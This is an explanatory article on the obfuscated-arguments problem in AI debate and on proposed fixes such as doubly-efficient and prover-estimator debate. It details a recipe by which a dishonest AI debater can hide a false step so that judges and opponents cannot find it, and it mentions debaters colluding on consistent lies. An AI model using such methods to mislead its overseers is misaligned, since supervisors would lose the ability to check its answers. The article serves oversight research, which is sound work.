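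An obfuscated argument must have few flaws relative to its length. If 100 steps out of 1,000 were wrong, a judge who checked 50 at random would find at least one flaw more than 99% of the time. Obfuscated arguments therefore tend to be conjunctive, meaning that a single false step makes them fail. An argument that could tolerate a few errors would need many to reach a false conclusion, and random checks would find them.

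The argument works only if the dishonest debater does not know where the flaw is either. Debaters in AI debate are usually copies of one model, and cross-examination relies on the assumption that each knows what the other knows. If the dishonest debater knew which step was false, the honest debater would know too and could dispute it.

Later definitions differ slightly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a claim broken into subclaims, only one of which is false, where the opponent can do no better than guess at random which one it is. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, at least one of the subproblems has a false answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the problem by the work each side must do. In their definition, the dishonest debater can use an efficient strategy that forces an honest opponent to solve an intractable problem to win.

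### A recipe for building one

Barnes and Christiano also gave a general method for building these arguments. The debater starts with an answer it must defend, true or false, and looks for a related subclaim. The subclaim should probably be true if the answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It should be substantial enough to support the answer if assumed, even wrongly, and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. If the opponent disputes the subclaim or the implication, the debater applies the same method to the disputed part.

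If the answer is wrong, then the subclaim is false or the step from it to the answer is faulty. An honest debater would dispute the subclaim if they knew it was almost certainly false, and the step if they knew the subclaim was almost certainly true. But when the subclaim has a 50% chance of being true, the honest debater has no reason to dispute one rather than the other.

If the honest debater guesses wrong about where the error is, the dishonest debater's job becomes easier. If the honest debater disputes a true subclaim, the dishonest debater only has to defend a true claim. If the honest debater disputes the step to the answer when the subclaim is false, the dishonest debater can argue from that subclaim as if it were true. After many rounds, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has collected many false assumptions that make its conclusion easy to support.

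### The recipe in formal logic

A version in formal logic shows exactly how the flaw moves around. Let F be the false claim that the dishonest debater wants to defend. It picks a proposition A that is 50% likely to be true and makes two claims:

1. A
2. A ⇒ F

The arrow means "implies". In formal logic, an implication is false only when the part before the arrow is true and the part after it is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false. If A is true, then A ⇒ F is false, and if A is false, then claim 1 is false.

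The debater now supports each claim with two more, using new propositions B and C that are also 50% likely to be true. To support A, it claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To support A ⇒ F, it claims C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). These four claims are the leaves of the argument, the claims at the ends of its branches. Their truth depends on A, B and C as follows:

| A | B | C | B ⇒ A | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
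|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | either | true | true | true | **false** | true |
| true | either | false | true | true | true | **false** |
| false | true | either | **false** | true | true | true |
| false | false | either | true | **false** | true | true |

Each row has exactly one false leaf. If A, B and C are independent, the four rows are equally likely, so each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one.

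The debater uses the subclaim B ⇒ A rather than B because B ⇒ A fits the recipe. If A is true, B ⇒ A must be true. If A is false, B ⇒ A is true only when B is false, which has a 50% chance. If the debater claimed B instead, B could be false even when A was true, and the argument would then contain a second flaw.

Each further level of the argument doubles the number of leaves and halves the chance that any particular leaf is false. Ten levels give 1,024 leaves, so the honest debater can give each only about a 0.1% chance of being false. A judge who checks 50 leaves at random has about a 5% chance of finding the false one, and would need to check 512 for an even chance. If the honest debater has to guess which half to dispute at each level of a recursive debate, the debate reaches the false leaf only once in 1,024 tries on average.

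The dishonest debater has to come up with only one new proposition for each of the ten levels, because a debate follows a single path through the argument. The complete argument, with its 1,024 leaves, would need 1,023 different propositions.

The leaves are hard to fault because each is false in very few cases. The leaf (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A, for example, is equivalent to "A or B", which is false only if both A and B are false. With ten levels, each leaf is false only if ten propositions have one particular combination of truth values. The derivation works only if neither debater can tell whether these propositions are true. In logic, the debater making the argument can assume this, but in a debate about physics it has to find real subclaims that an expert opponent is equally unsure about.

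### The example of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two very large prime numbers. Computers can quickly show that such a number is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors, but finding those factors is extremely hard. In their example, the debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself.

The honest debater runs a test showing that RSA-2048 is composite, and proves that the test is reliable. The proof states a lemma, which is an intermediate mathematical result, and shows that the lemma implies the test is correct. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. It chooses X so that both claims seem about equally likely. An honest debater who could always tell which claim to dispute could factor RSA-2048.

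The example works better if both claims concern only the smaller factor of RSA-2048. If the claims were that there is no factor below the square root and none above it, both would plainly be false, because there is one on each side. The dishonest debater can instead claim that there is no factor below X and none between X and the square root, choosing X so that the smaller factor is equally likely to be in either range. Exactly one claim is then false. The debaters could keep halving the disputed range, but reaching a single number would take about a thousand rounds, and the honest debater would have to guess correctly in nearly every one.

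The honest debater can say that it knows one of the claims is wrong but not which, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable. If the debate continues down either argument, it reaches a step that one side calls correct and the other calls probably correct, with a small chance of error. That step is always correct in the honest argument, and in the dishonest argument it is wrong only in the rare debates that happen to reach a factor.

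Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. The opponent should have been able to find any mistake in the proof, so its failure to do so is evidence that the proof is sound, while failure to find a factor does not support the dishonest argument in the same way. The judge could also learn to reject arguments that depend on problems known to be intractable. In her interview with Filan, Barnes added that the proof is fairly short, which makes a vague complaint about a hidden mistake unconvincing.

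Cases are harder when the dishonest argument does not depend on a recognisable puzzle. Barnes and Christiano noted that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, and they drew examples from their own physics questions.

### Argument trees from physics

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They gave three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of questions, with the honest and dishonest answers beside each question. In one tree, the dishonest answer to the main question is "It speeds up", which should be right if the answer to both of its subquestions is "yes". Subquestions can have their own subquestions.

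Such a tree can be flawed in two ways. The answers to some subquestions may not really support the answer above them, or a dishonest answer may be clearly worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw without examining every question. At each early branch, they could not tell which half of the tree contained it.

A reader who commented on the post pointed out that the honest debater in the ball example gave the same probabilities as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false, since it doubted every part equally. In the logical version, the honest debater's doubt is also spread evenly over the leaves. The honest debater in the ball example knew a lot of physics, but this did not help it find the flaw.

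Honest arguments can also be long and conjunctive, so a judge can't simply distrust every argument of that kind. Barnes and Christiano checked this by starting to write out honest arguments for two of their questions. One argument tree had around 30 questions when it was less than half complete. The other had more than 20, and only one of its branches had reached a claim simple enough for the judge to decide. An error in any of many places could have undermined the whole argument.

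*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a general reason for this. An AI system may reach an answer through short reasoning, but the version that people can judge is far too long for it to write out. An honest expert has the same difficulty with a layperson, because the expert's shortcuts and intuitions need arguments of their own.

The judge would also have to notice small differences. In the honest trees, the largest disagreement at a leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. Small doubts accumulate in a conjunctive argument, where every step must be true. If thirty independent steps are each 96% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 29%.

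Poor preparation can also make an honest argument lose. In the iceberg tree, the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one claim, because the claim's author had not considered which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it. The debater would have had to rebuild that part around all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in both air and water.

The researchers constructed all of these trees themselves in 2020. When the commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that they had not done this systematically and that she would be excited to see such experiments. She told Filan in 2021 that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", but had not robustly shown by experiment that the method works. She also said that some arguments about mechanics might look suspicious to her,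 because arguments from energy tend to be simpler than arguments from forces, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. An obfuscated argument only has to look ordinary to the judge, who may not know what a reasonable argument looks like on any topic.

A direct test would give the trees to physicists who did not help build them and measure how often they choose the faulty half. No published study appears to have run this test. A failure to build convincing trees would not settle the matter, because Barnes thought AI models might be able to use this strategy even if people are not naturally good at it. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides a related resource for oversight research, datasets with annotated reasoning errors. Somebody could locate those errors, so finding them is a different task from finding a flaw that neither debater can locate.

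## Why the honest debater may have no winning reply

An honest debater who faces an obfuscated argument can still tell the judge that the conclusion is false and that some step must therefore be wrong. Barnes and Christiano argued that this reply need not win, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Knowing that a conclusion is false does not tell a debater which step of the argument for it is false.
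2. Some true conclusions also have only long, conjunctive arguments that the judge could follow.
3. The judge sees the same thing in both cases: a complicated argument, one debater who says it probably has no flaw, and another who says it probably has a flaw somewhere.
4. The honest debater cannot prove to the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one.

Suppose a debate ends without anyone showing the judge a false step. If the judge trusts every unrefuted argument, obfuscated arguments win, so the debate loses soundness. If the judge distrusts unrefuted arguments, a dishonest debater can defeat a true answer by claiming that the long argument for it must contain a mistake, so the debate loses completeness.

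If the two cases look the same to the judge, the judge will accept the argument equally often in both, whatever rule the judge follows. Completeness requires that rate to be above one half and soundness requires it to be below one half, so no rule can provide both.

### Whether the honest side could find the flaw

The premise most open to doubt is that an expert who knows the conclusion is false will still fail to find the false step. Ngo (2021), in *Why I'm excited about Debate*, questioned how far the physics debates support it. The puzzles are deliberately counterintuitive and sometimes confuse people with doctorates in physics. Someone who can solve a puzzle one way often cannot judge a different approach to it. The debates may therefore be better evidence about debaters with patchy knowledge of a subject than about those who know it thoroughly. Ngo thought experts might need only a few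 weeks of practice on everyday physics questions to refute the misleading arguments.

Irving thinks that scalable oversight experiments since 2020 have been underpowered, in various ways, to detect obfuscated arguments. If he is right, their failure to find the problem is only weak evidence that it is absent. He hopes for more experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to test for it.

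Ngo also pointed out that the debaters in these experiments could not make empirical predictions. In his rough summary of intellectual history, people debated for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics. Then they started testing predictions and soon had a scientific revolution.

Testing could help a lot against the logical version of the recipe for obfuscated arguments. If an experiment settles whether the proposition A is true, the honest debater also learns whether to dispute A or the step from A to the false conclusion. With one such experiment at each of ten levels, the honest debater would find the only false step among 1,024. However, the dishonest debater chooses the propositions, and would have a strong reason to choose ones that nobody can test.

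### Whether true answers need long arguments

In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater had a short proof that the number is composite. If true answers usually had short arguments, the judge could safely distrust long ones.

Barnes and Christiano thought experts are justified in being 90% confident about many more questions than they could settle for a layperson in a reasonable time. To settle a question, the expert must write an argument that establishes the answer with 90% confidence, and the layperson must be able to check every step. An expert's argument is compact because it uses sophisticated concepts, which the expert may trust from experience without ever having derived them from anything simpler.

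AI debaters might have less trouble with this than people do. In her interview with Filan, Barnes suggested that people may discard their reasoning after using it because keeping it was never very useful to them. Debate rewards models for explaining themselves convincingly, so training might make their reasoning clearer to themselves and to the judge. She hoped this would happen but had no evidence that it would.

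### Whether the judge could tell the cases apart

Barnes and Christiano looked for features that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Obfuscated arguments are long and do not follow the reasoning that led the debater to its belief, but the same can be true of an honest argument written for a layperson. Debaters could also use the tactic to create confusion in free-text debates, so it did not depend on the structured rules.

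Spot checks reveal very little about a long argument. Suppose a judge who is 50% confident in an argument checks 50 of its 1,024 steps and finds them all true. A sound argument always passes this check, and an argument with one false step passes about 95% of the time. The judge's confidence should therefore rise only to 1 / (1 + 0.95), or about 51%.

The opponent's failure to find a flaw can be much better evidence. Let q be the probability that, if the argument had a flaw, the opponent would have found it and shown it to the judge. When the opponent shows none, an undecided judge's confidence in the argument should rise from 50% to 1 / (2 − q). That is about 91% if q is 90%, but only about 53% if q is 10%. In the RSA-2048 example, q is high for the honest debater's short proof and close to zero for the dishonest debater's claims about factors.

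An honest debater with a sound argument therefore wants to convince the judge that q is high. Barnes and Christiano gave three reasons why the debater might fail. The value of q may be low, the debater may not know the value, or the debater may know that q is high only from an intuition, formed by seeing many similar arguments, that it cannot pass on to the judge.

In the comments on the post, a reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might be hard to defend. A physicist who has worked on many problems might say only that one approach feels messy and another feels clean. The dishonest debater can also use the same tactics in the new debate to defend the claim that its argument is normal.

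### Writing out the whole argument

Another reader proposed that each debater first write a detailed argument in language the judge understands. The debaters would then read each other's arguments and quote short passages from them. If the honest debater quoted a passage and called it unsupported, the dishonest debater would have to produce the sentences that support it.

Barnes replied that writing out the whole argument does work, and is close to how she imagined people would run debates in practice. The flaw has to be somewhere in the text, which the opponent has time to read. But the method covers only questions whose arguments are short enough to write out. If every claim rests on two others, an argument with 20 levels ends in about a million claims, which a computer could write down, but one with 200 levels ends in about 10^60, far too many to write down. Debate had been attractive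 because it would need only 200 rounds to follow one path through the larger argument.

In the analogy with complexity theory, the loss takes debate from PSPACE down to the class MA (Merlin–Arthur), in which Merlin writes a proof and Arthur checks it. The proof's length and Arthur's working time may grow only polynomially with the length of the question. MA is roughly NP, except that Arthur may use randomness to decide what to check and must reach the right verdict with high probability. Every problem in MA is also in PSPACE, and complexity theorists believe that PSPACE contains many problems outside MA. Merlin can find any proof that exists, but a real model can only write arguments it is able to find.

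Barnes told Filan that a second debater may add nothing in the worst case. If the argument is purely conjunctive and the honest debater has no idea where the flaw is, the honest debater chooses a claim to dispute at random, which the judge could do alone. Barnes found this equivalence fairly clear for conjunctive arguments but less so for arguments that offer alternative lines of support for the same claim. She was also not sure that the team had got all the proofs right, so the limit to MA is better treated as a strong conjecture about debate in general.

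On this view, the judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose it when it is wrong. That holds for arguments small enough to check almost completely, and for long arguments that fail only when a sizeable share of their steps are false. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind. They concluded that supervisors would have to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or find a way to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying it step by step.

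### Knowledge that comes from patterns

Barnes and Christiano's working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning towards it in steps or by generalising from many cases. Debate checks steps, so it handles the second kind of knowledge badly.

Barnes gave Filan an example from physics. One debater says that a certain kind of problem is easier to get right by considering energy than by considering forces. It has no logical argument for this, only its experience of trying many problems. The other debater claims the opposite experience. In principle, the debaters could settle this by recursion. The one who favours energy claims that the method worked well on the first half of the problems and on the second half, and the opponent disputes whichever claim is false.

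But a model that learns efficiently keeps the habit and discards the record of the problems that formed it, so it has no record of how well the method worked on each half. An opponent who is sure that the overall claim is false then has to guess which half to dispute, as in the debate about a false total in a very large range.

Christiano's proposed answer is imitative generalisation, which he and Barnes also called "learning the prior". The method goes through the data once and records what can be learned from them in a form people can examine, rather than returning to the data whenever somebody appeals to experience. Barnes described an impractical version in which the record is a very long text of rules and facts about the world.

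A computer searches through many candidate texts. For each one, people estimate its prior probability (how plausible it was before anyone looked at the data) and how likely each item in the data would be if the text were true. A text scores well if it was plausible to begin with and makes the data likely. The texts are far too long for anyone to read, so debaters would help by pointing out the parts that matter for each estimate.

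Barnes illustrated the idea with photographs of dogs. People who know nothing about breeds have a set of labelled photographs and want to label a new set. In the labelled set, every husky stands on snow, so an ordinary image classifier may learn to look for snow and then miss a husky standing on grass. Under imitative generalisation, the computer searches for written instructions that help the people label the first set correctly. "Call it a husky if there is snow" and "call it a husky if it is grey and fluffy and looks like a wolf" might fit those photographs equally well. People know enough about animals to find the second instruction more plausible, so they use it to label the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate their labels.

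In a debate about energy and forces, the debaters could then consult the winning text, so neither would have to remember the individual problems. A line of argument would end either in a step the judge can check or in something the text records as a lesson from the data.

Barnes acknowledged that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work. One obstacle is that a candidate text could tell people to copy the output of a large neural network. This might fit the data perfectly, but people would again have to trust a system they cannot examine. Giving this text a low prior probability would help only if some readable text fit the data well enough to beat it. Barnes thought that writing out everything AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, has learned would be horribly inefficient, and people would not understand the result.

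She suggested replacing the text with a neural network with labelled parts, such as "fur detector". The search would adjust the network and the labels together. If a boat detector had the label "pointy ear detector", people who relied on the label would misidentify the dogs. This problem is close to that of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, where it is also hard to turn a huge number of learned values into something a person understands.

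### Debaters who must learn what persuades the judge

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) also focus on learning, but they study how the debaters learn to debate. Most theory treats an AI system's advantage over people as extra computing power. Lechner and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main advantage, because even a superhuman AI probably cannot solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems. When a system such as AlphaFold seems to solve such a problem, it has more likely learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

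Earlier proofs show that a debater with the right answer has a winning strategy, but the debater may never find it. In Lechner and colleagues' model, a new question arrives in each round. A Proposer answers yes or no, a Responder opposes the answer, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know which rules the judge might be using, but not which one the judge uses. They see the verdicts but never learn the true answers. Any wrong answer from the Proposer counts as a mistake, whatever the verdict.

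In one example, both debaters know that the right answer to every ordinary question is "no". The Proposer can defend this answer with either of two arguments. A good reply defeats one of them and no reply defeats the other, but which is which varies unpredictably from question to question. The Proposer can therefore know the right answer every time and still lose half the debates. Long arguments aren't the cause, since each debater makes only one statement of one bit.

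The example also includes one easy question, whose answer the judge reveals whatever the debaters say. Debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake, the first time they see it. Opposed debaters can be wrong half the time, even if each does as well as it can guarantee in the worst case. The Proposer cannot guarantee winning more than half of the ordinary debates, so a Proposer that guesses randomly at the easy question forever, and wins half the time, meets this standard. A Proposer that remembered the easy answer would also meet it, so the theorem shows only that opposed debaters who meet the standard can fail.

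In another example, every Responder loses every round against a Proposer who always has an unbeatable argument, so a Responder that cares only about its worst-case losses has no reason to prefer objecting to agreeing. But a Responder that always agrees leaves the Proposer wrong in at least a quarter of rounds on average, while one that always objects keeps the Proposer's expected total to at most 1.5 mistakes. Lechner and colleagues propose scoring the Responder by its regret, meaning the losses a different reply could have avoided.

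They suggest training with cooperating debaters as an underexplored alternative. This assumes that the debaters' goal is to reach the right answer, and the difficulty is giving them that goal. Irving and colleagues made debate adversarial in 2018 because two debaters who share a reward could agree on consistent lies.

Wrong verdicts can also multiply the debaters' mistakes in this model. Suppose cooperating debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. If d is 10 and k is 100, this is on the order of a thousand. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the right answer in all but k cases, the number of mistakes can stay close to k when k is large. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomised method that keeps the expected number of mistakes by cooperating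 debaters to at most 16kd. These results count mistakes and ignore computing time, so obfuscated arguments would be an additional problem.

### The same problem in iterated amplification

Iterated distillation and amplification, often shortened to iterated amplification, is Christiano's proposal for supervising AI on hard tasks. It doesn't use an opponent. A model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person takes on a larger task and passes parts of it to the model, and a new model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together. After many repetitions, the latest model should answer a question as a large tree of people would if they divided it among themselves.

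Commenters on Barnes and Christiano's post asked how obfuscated arguments affect this method. Barnes answered that the equivalent is a decomposition containing questions that the model does not know how to answer. For example, the question of whether RSA-2048 has any smaller factors could be split into separate questions about two ranges. A model that cannot factor the number can only guess at each answer, and two guesses of "no" would combine into the false conclusion that the number is prime. This can happen without any dishonesty. From outside, a tree of questions like these can look like one with a good decomposition and a right answer, and telling them apart may require unpacking the whole tree.

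Barnes told Filan that a winning strategy for a dishonest debater generally corresponds to a way for amplification to go wrong. She and Christiano mostly expected developers to use something closer to amplification, while Irving was more inclined to expect something like debate. Debate was easier to study with people. Amplification on a tree of 30 questions needs 30 people if none of them may see the whole tree, but a debate about the same tree needs only two debaters and a judge.

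### How much the problem limits debate

Barnes and Christiano wanted a method that would let people learn anything a model knows. For example, if a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, its supervisors should be able to learn them. Obfuscated arguments are a serious failure by that standard, and Barnes told Filan that they make debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping".

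Ngo thought the goal of extracting everything an AI system knows was unrealistic, and he was not sure what it would mean. People themselves have much knowledge that they cannot put into words even when they try. A method that reliably extracted part of an AI system's knowledge would still be useful. Preventing a catastrophe only requires reasoning good enough to detect one, which should be easier than settling every subtle question. People already knew that debate fails on some problems, such as breaking codes, so Ngo thought the open question was how many important problems are like that.

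How reassuring this is depends on whether a dishonest debater can choose which questions debate fails on. If only certain questions are intractable, supervisors can avoid them or treat the answers with suspicion. But Barnes and Christiano claimed that a dishonest debater can often create the difficulty, even on a question that the honest debater can answer easily. Debate might then fail on exactly the questions that a model answers dishonestly. Their only evidence that a debater can create the difficulty this way was their own physics examples.

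Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected on different grounds in a comment under Ngo's post. He argued that people can tell good arguments from bad ones only up to a certain intensity of search, and that a system searching harder than that for highly rated statements will find ones that break the rater's judgment. Suppose a rating is the sum of a statement's true value and an independent error, both normally distributed around zero. If the two have equal variance, a statement rated 3 has an average true value of 1.5. If the error has ten times the variance, a statement rated 11 has an average true value of only 1.

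Ngo agreed that debate would eventually fail in this way, but he hoped it would first let people evaluate more complex arguments and so help them find an alignment method that scales further. Another commenter suggested having people judge single steps in isolation, as in a mathematical proof, so that no step is too complex for a person. This would protect the judge from overwhelming rhetoric, but not from an obfuscated argument, which can win even if the judge never misjudges a step.

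Yudkowsky and Irving returned to scalable oversight in a public debate in August 2026, recorded by the forum user gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*. Yudkowsky began by saying that he expected aligning superintelligent systems to be beyond current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Irving thinks debate can work despite obfuscated arguments under certain conditions, one of which is that the first debater knows how to answer the claims correctly. Without this condition, he said, one could use algebra to rewrite a problem so that plenty of independent evidence for the answer always exists, even though no debater may be able to compute it.

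## Debate rules that do not require the honest side to find the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and their colleagues designed two sets of debate rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can win. In doubly-efficient debate, from 2023, a fixed procedure sets the steps of the argument in advance, so an honest debater can carry out the same steps and notice any departure from them. In prover-estimator debate, from 2025, one debater chooses the steps, but the other only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true.

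### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues considered an AI system that drafts laws or contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage matters, but having experts read every draft in full during training would be far too expensive. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official. He drafted laws that gave him great power, and the legislators who passed them did not realise how much. In a debate, a second drafter as skilled as Moses would check the draft and have a reason to expose him.

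Suppose a procedure for reviewing a bill asks the same question about each of its 10,000 clauses: would a careful lawyer say that this clause gives someone unexpected powers? The bill passes if the answer is always no. The debate has three steps:

1. Debater A carries out the whole procedure and writes down every step, including its prediction of the lawyer's answer about each clause.
2. Debater B points to one step that it says is wrong.
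3. The judge checks only that step, asking a lawyer at most one question.

If A's verdict is false, at least one of A's steps is wrong, and B can find it by running the procedure and comparing results. If every step is right, any objection from B fails. The honest debater therefore needs only slightly more computing power than the procedure takes, even if its opponent has unlimited power. The judge asks no more questions about a bill with ten million clauses than about one with ten. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

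A cannot build an obfuscated argument here, because it cannot choose its subclaims and B can check every step of the procedure. To spare the judge a long transcript, A could state only where the computation stands halfway through, and the debaters could keep halving the disputed part, as in the prime-counting debate. B can work out the correct halfway state, so it does not have to guess which half to dispute.

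In the proofs, the lawyer's answers come from a human-judgment oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer in one step. The proofs don't depend on how the oracle works inside. The debaters consult it by predicting what people would say. The judge consults it by asking real people, so only the judge's questions take up human time. An oracle can also represent search results or sensor readings.

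The black box is also why Brown-Cohen and colleagues used two debaters. Complexity theorists already had methods that let a weak checker verify the work of one powerful, untrusted prover. But those methods need a precise mathematical description of the task, and the main theorems behind them are false for computations that can consult an arbitrary black box. Competition between two debaters avoids this problem. More recently, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presented doubly-efficient single-prover protocols for computations that consult a black box, so a second debater may not always be necessary.

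The procedure can also include checking a solution that A proposes. For example, a researcher might ask whether caffeine improves learning in college students and let A design the study. A writes a plan and justifies each part, and the procedure is then to check every justification and carry out the plan. This covers any problem whose solution people could verify given enough time to examine the whole argument.

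*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how little of such a debate the judge has to read. For a computation made of simple logical operations, one debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other names one that is wrong. With about a million operations, the judge reads only 23 bits: 20 to learn which operation is in dispute, one for its claimed result and two for its inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits needs to grow only with the logarithm of the question's length. However, the paper assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not address obfuscated arguments.

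### When people disagree about a step

Human judgments are rarely as definite as the lawyer's answers above. A review of caffeine studies might exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw, for example, and raters may disagree about whether a study has one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore gave a second version of the 2023 protocol, in which the oracle answers each question at random, with a fixed probability for each possible answer.

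Each round settles one step of the procedure:

1. Debater A reports the probability that the answer to this step is yes, say 75%.
2. An independent copy of each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1. If the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, they add up to 1.3, and the debaters drop the whole number to get 0.3.
3. The answer is yes if the result is at most 0.75, so here it is yes. The procedure continues from that answer.
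4. Debater B may stop the debate and accuse A of misreporting the probability.

The two copies have to choose their numbers without seeing each other's, because otherwise the one that chose last could control the result. As long as one of them chooses at random, the result is random.

If B never stops the debate, the judge accepts the final answer. If B stops it, the judge puts the disputed question to many raters and compares the share who say yes with A's report. A wins if the two are close enough, and otherwise B wins. Under these rules, the side defending the truth wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate makes the verdict more reliable.

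The judge cannot detect arbitrarily small errors by sampling, so small errors must not change the final answer by much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number K to measure how much they can change it. If no step's probability is off by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer can be off by at most K times that amount.

Suppose a procedure uses the answers to 1,000 questions and returns one of them at random. If each answer's probability of being yes falls by 0.1 percentage points, the probability of a final yes also falls by 0.1 points, so K is about 1. If the procedure instead returns yes only when all 1,000 answers are yes, lowering each probability from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of a final yes from 100% to about 37%, and K is about 1,000.

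The number of answers the judge needs grows with the square of K. With the paper's constants, when K is 1, A's report can be off by about a sixth of a percentage point, and the judge needs about 20 million answers to check a single disputed step. When K is 1,000, the judge needs about 20 trillion, far more than it would take to ask a large panel all 1,000 questions. The number is "constant" only in the sense that it does not grow with the length of the procedure. The protocol does not help with a conjunctive argument whose steps are matters of opinion.

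The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately and that those judgments are right often enough for the procedure to reach the correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could still work if the oracle answered some questions incorrectly.

### Why the problem returns when a debater chooses the steps

Doubly-efficient debate requires a debater to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. An AI programmer whose opponent reviews its code would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

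*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even a model that reaches its answer quickly may be unable to do this, because a version that people can judge might be about as long as the data the model learned from.

The post models the debaters' knowledge as a second oracle, which can answer everything the human-judgment oracle can and some harder questions, but may also return "I don't know". Suppose that a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and that each of these would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person. A full explanation would have a million steps, but it seems that debater A could write only 2,000. A would write out its own 1,000 steps, B would dispute one, and A would explain only that one, in another 1,000 steps. B would then dispute a step of the explanation, and the judge would check that step.

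But A can now choose 1,000 steps for which the debaters' oracle returns "I don't know" and claim an answer to each anyway. If one answer is wrong and B cannot tell which, B has to expand all 1,000, and the debate again grows to a million steps. The false claims about the factors of RSA-2048 work this way.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a possible defence, in which B shows that A cannot answer questions of this kind. B picks two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of A about the factors of the product. B knows the answer because it built the question, so it can catch a copy that bluffs or cannot answer. Cryptographers call such hidden knowledge a trapdoor. The copy must not be able to tell B's question from a real one, or it could admit ignorance only when tested.

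B cannot always build such questions. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a random-looking output, and finding an input that gives a particular output is extremely hard. If the output is part of the question, B can pick an input, compute its output and ask A to find an input that gives that output. If every question requires the same fixed output, B would have to find such an input itself before it could build the question.

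A reader also objected that the copy of A could answer "I don't know" to B's question, since it would notice that it doesn't know the factors. The reply conceded that B would need a way to show that the two questions are related in difficulty, and that nobody had found a useful definition of that relationship. It added that a different protocol with better properties was coming soon.

### Prover-estimator debate

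*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) announced a new protocol that changes who has to find the mistake. In earlier versions of recursive debate, one side split a claim into subclaims and the other chose one to attack. In the new protocol, the prover splits up the claim, the estimator assigns each subclaim a probability of being true, and the prover has to find an error in those probabilities. If neither debater can locate a flaw, the estimator wins.

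In code review, for example, a reviewer often cannot find the bug in a badly written program but can say that a bug is likely and ask for more tests. Similarly, if a program fails in a way that neither debater can identify, the estimator can give low probabilities to the claims that it works, and the prover won't be able to say which of them is unreasonable.

The rules and payoffs below are those of the corrected version of the paper, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues issued in July 2026 because the main theorem in the original preprint contained an error. They depend on a number ρ (rho), which sets how sensitive an argument may be to errors in its subclaims. With ρ equal to 2 and one level of subclaims, the debate runs as follows:

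1. The prover answers a question yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw comes out yes with that probability. If it matches the prover's answer, the prover earns 1/4 of a point.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right. It also splits the claim into subclaims and gives a rule by which they settle it.
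3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, and the rule turns it into a result of 1 for yes or 0 for no.
4. If the prover said "too low", it earns half of the result minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it earns half of that probability minus the result. If it said "about right", it earns nothing.
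5. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too low, too high or about right. The judge decides whether the subclaim is true, and the prover's earnings follow the same formula, without the halving.

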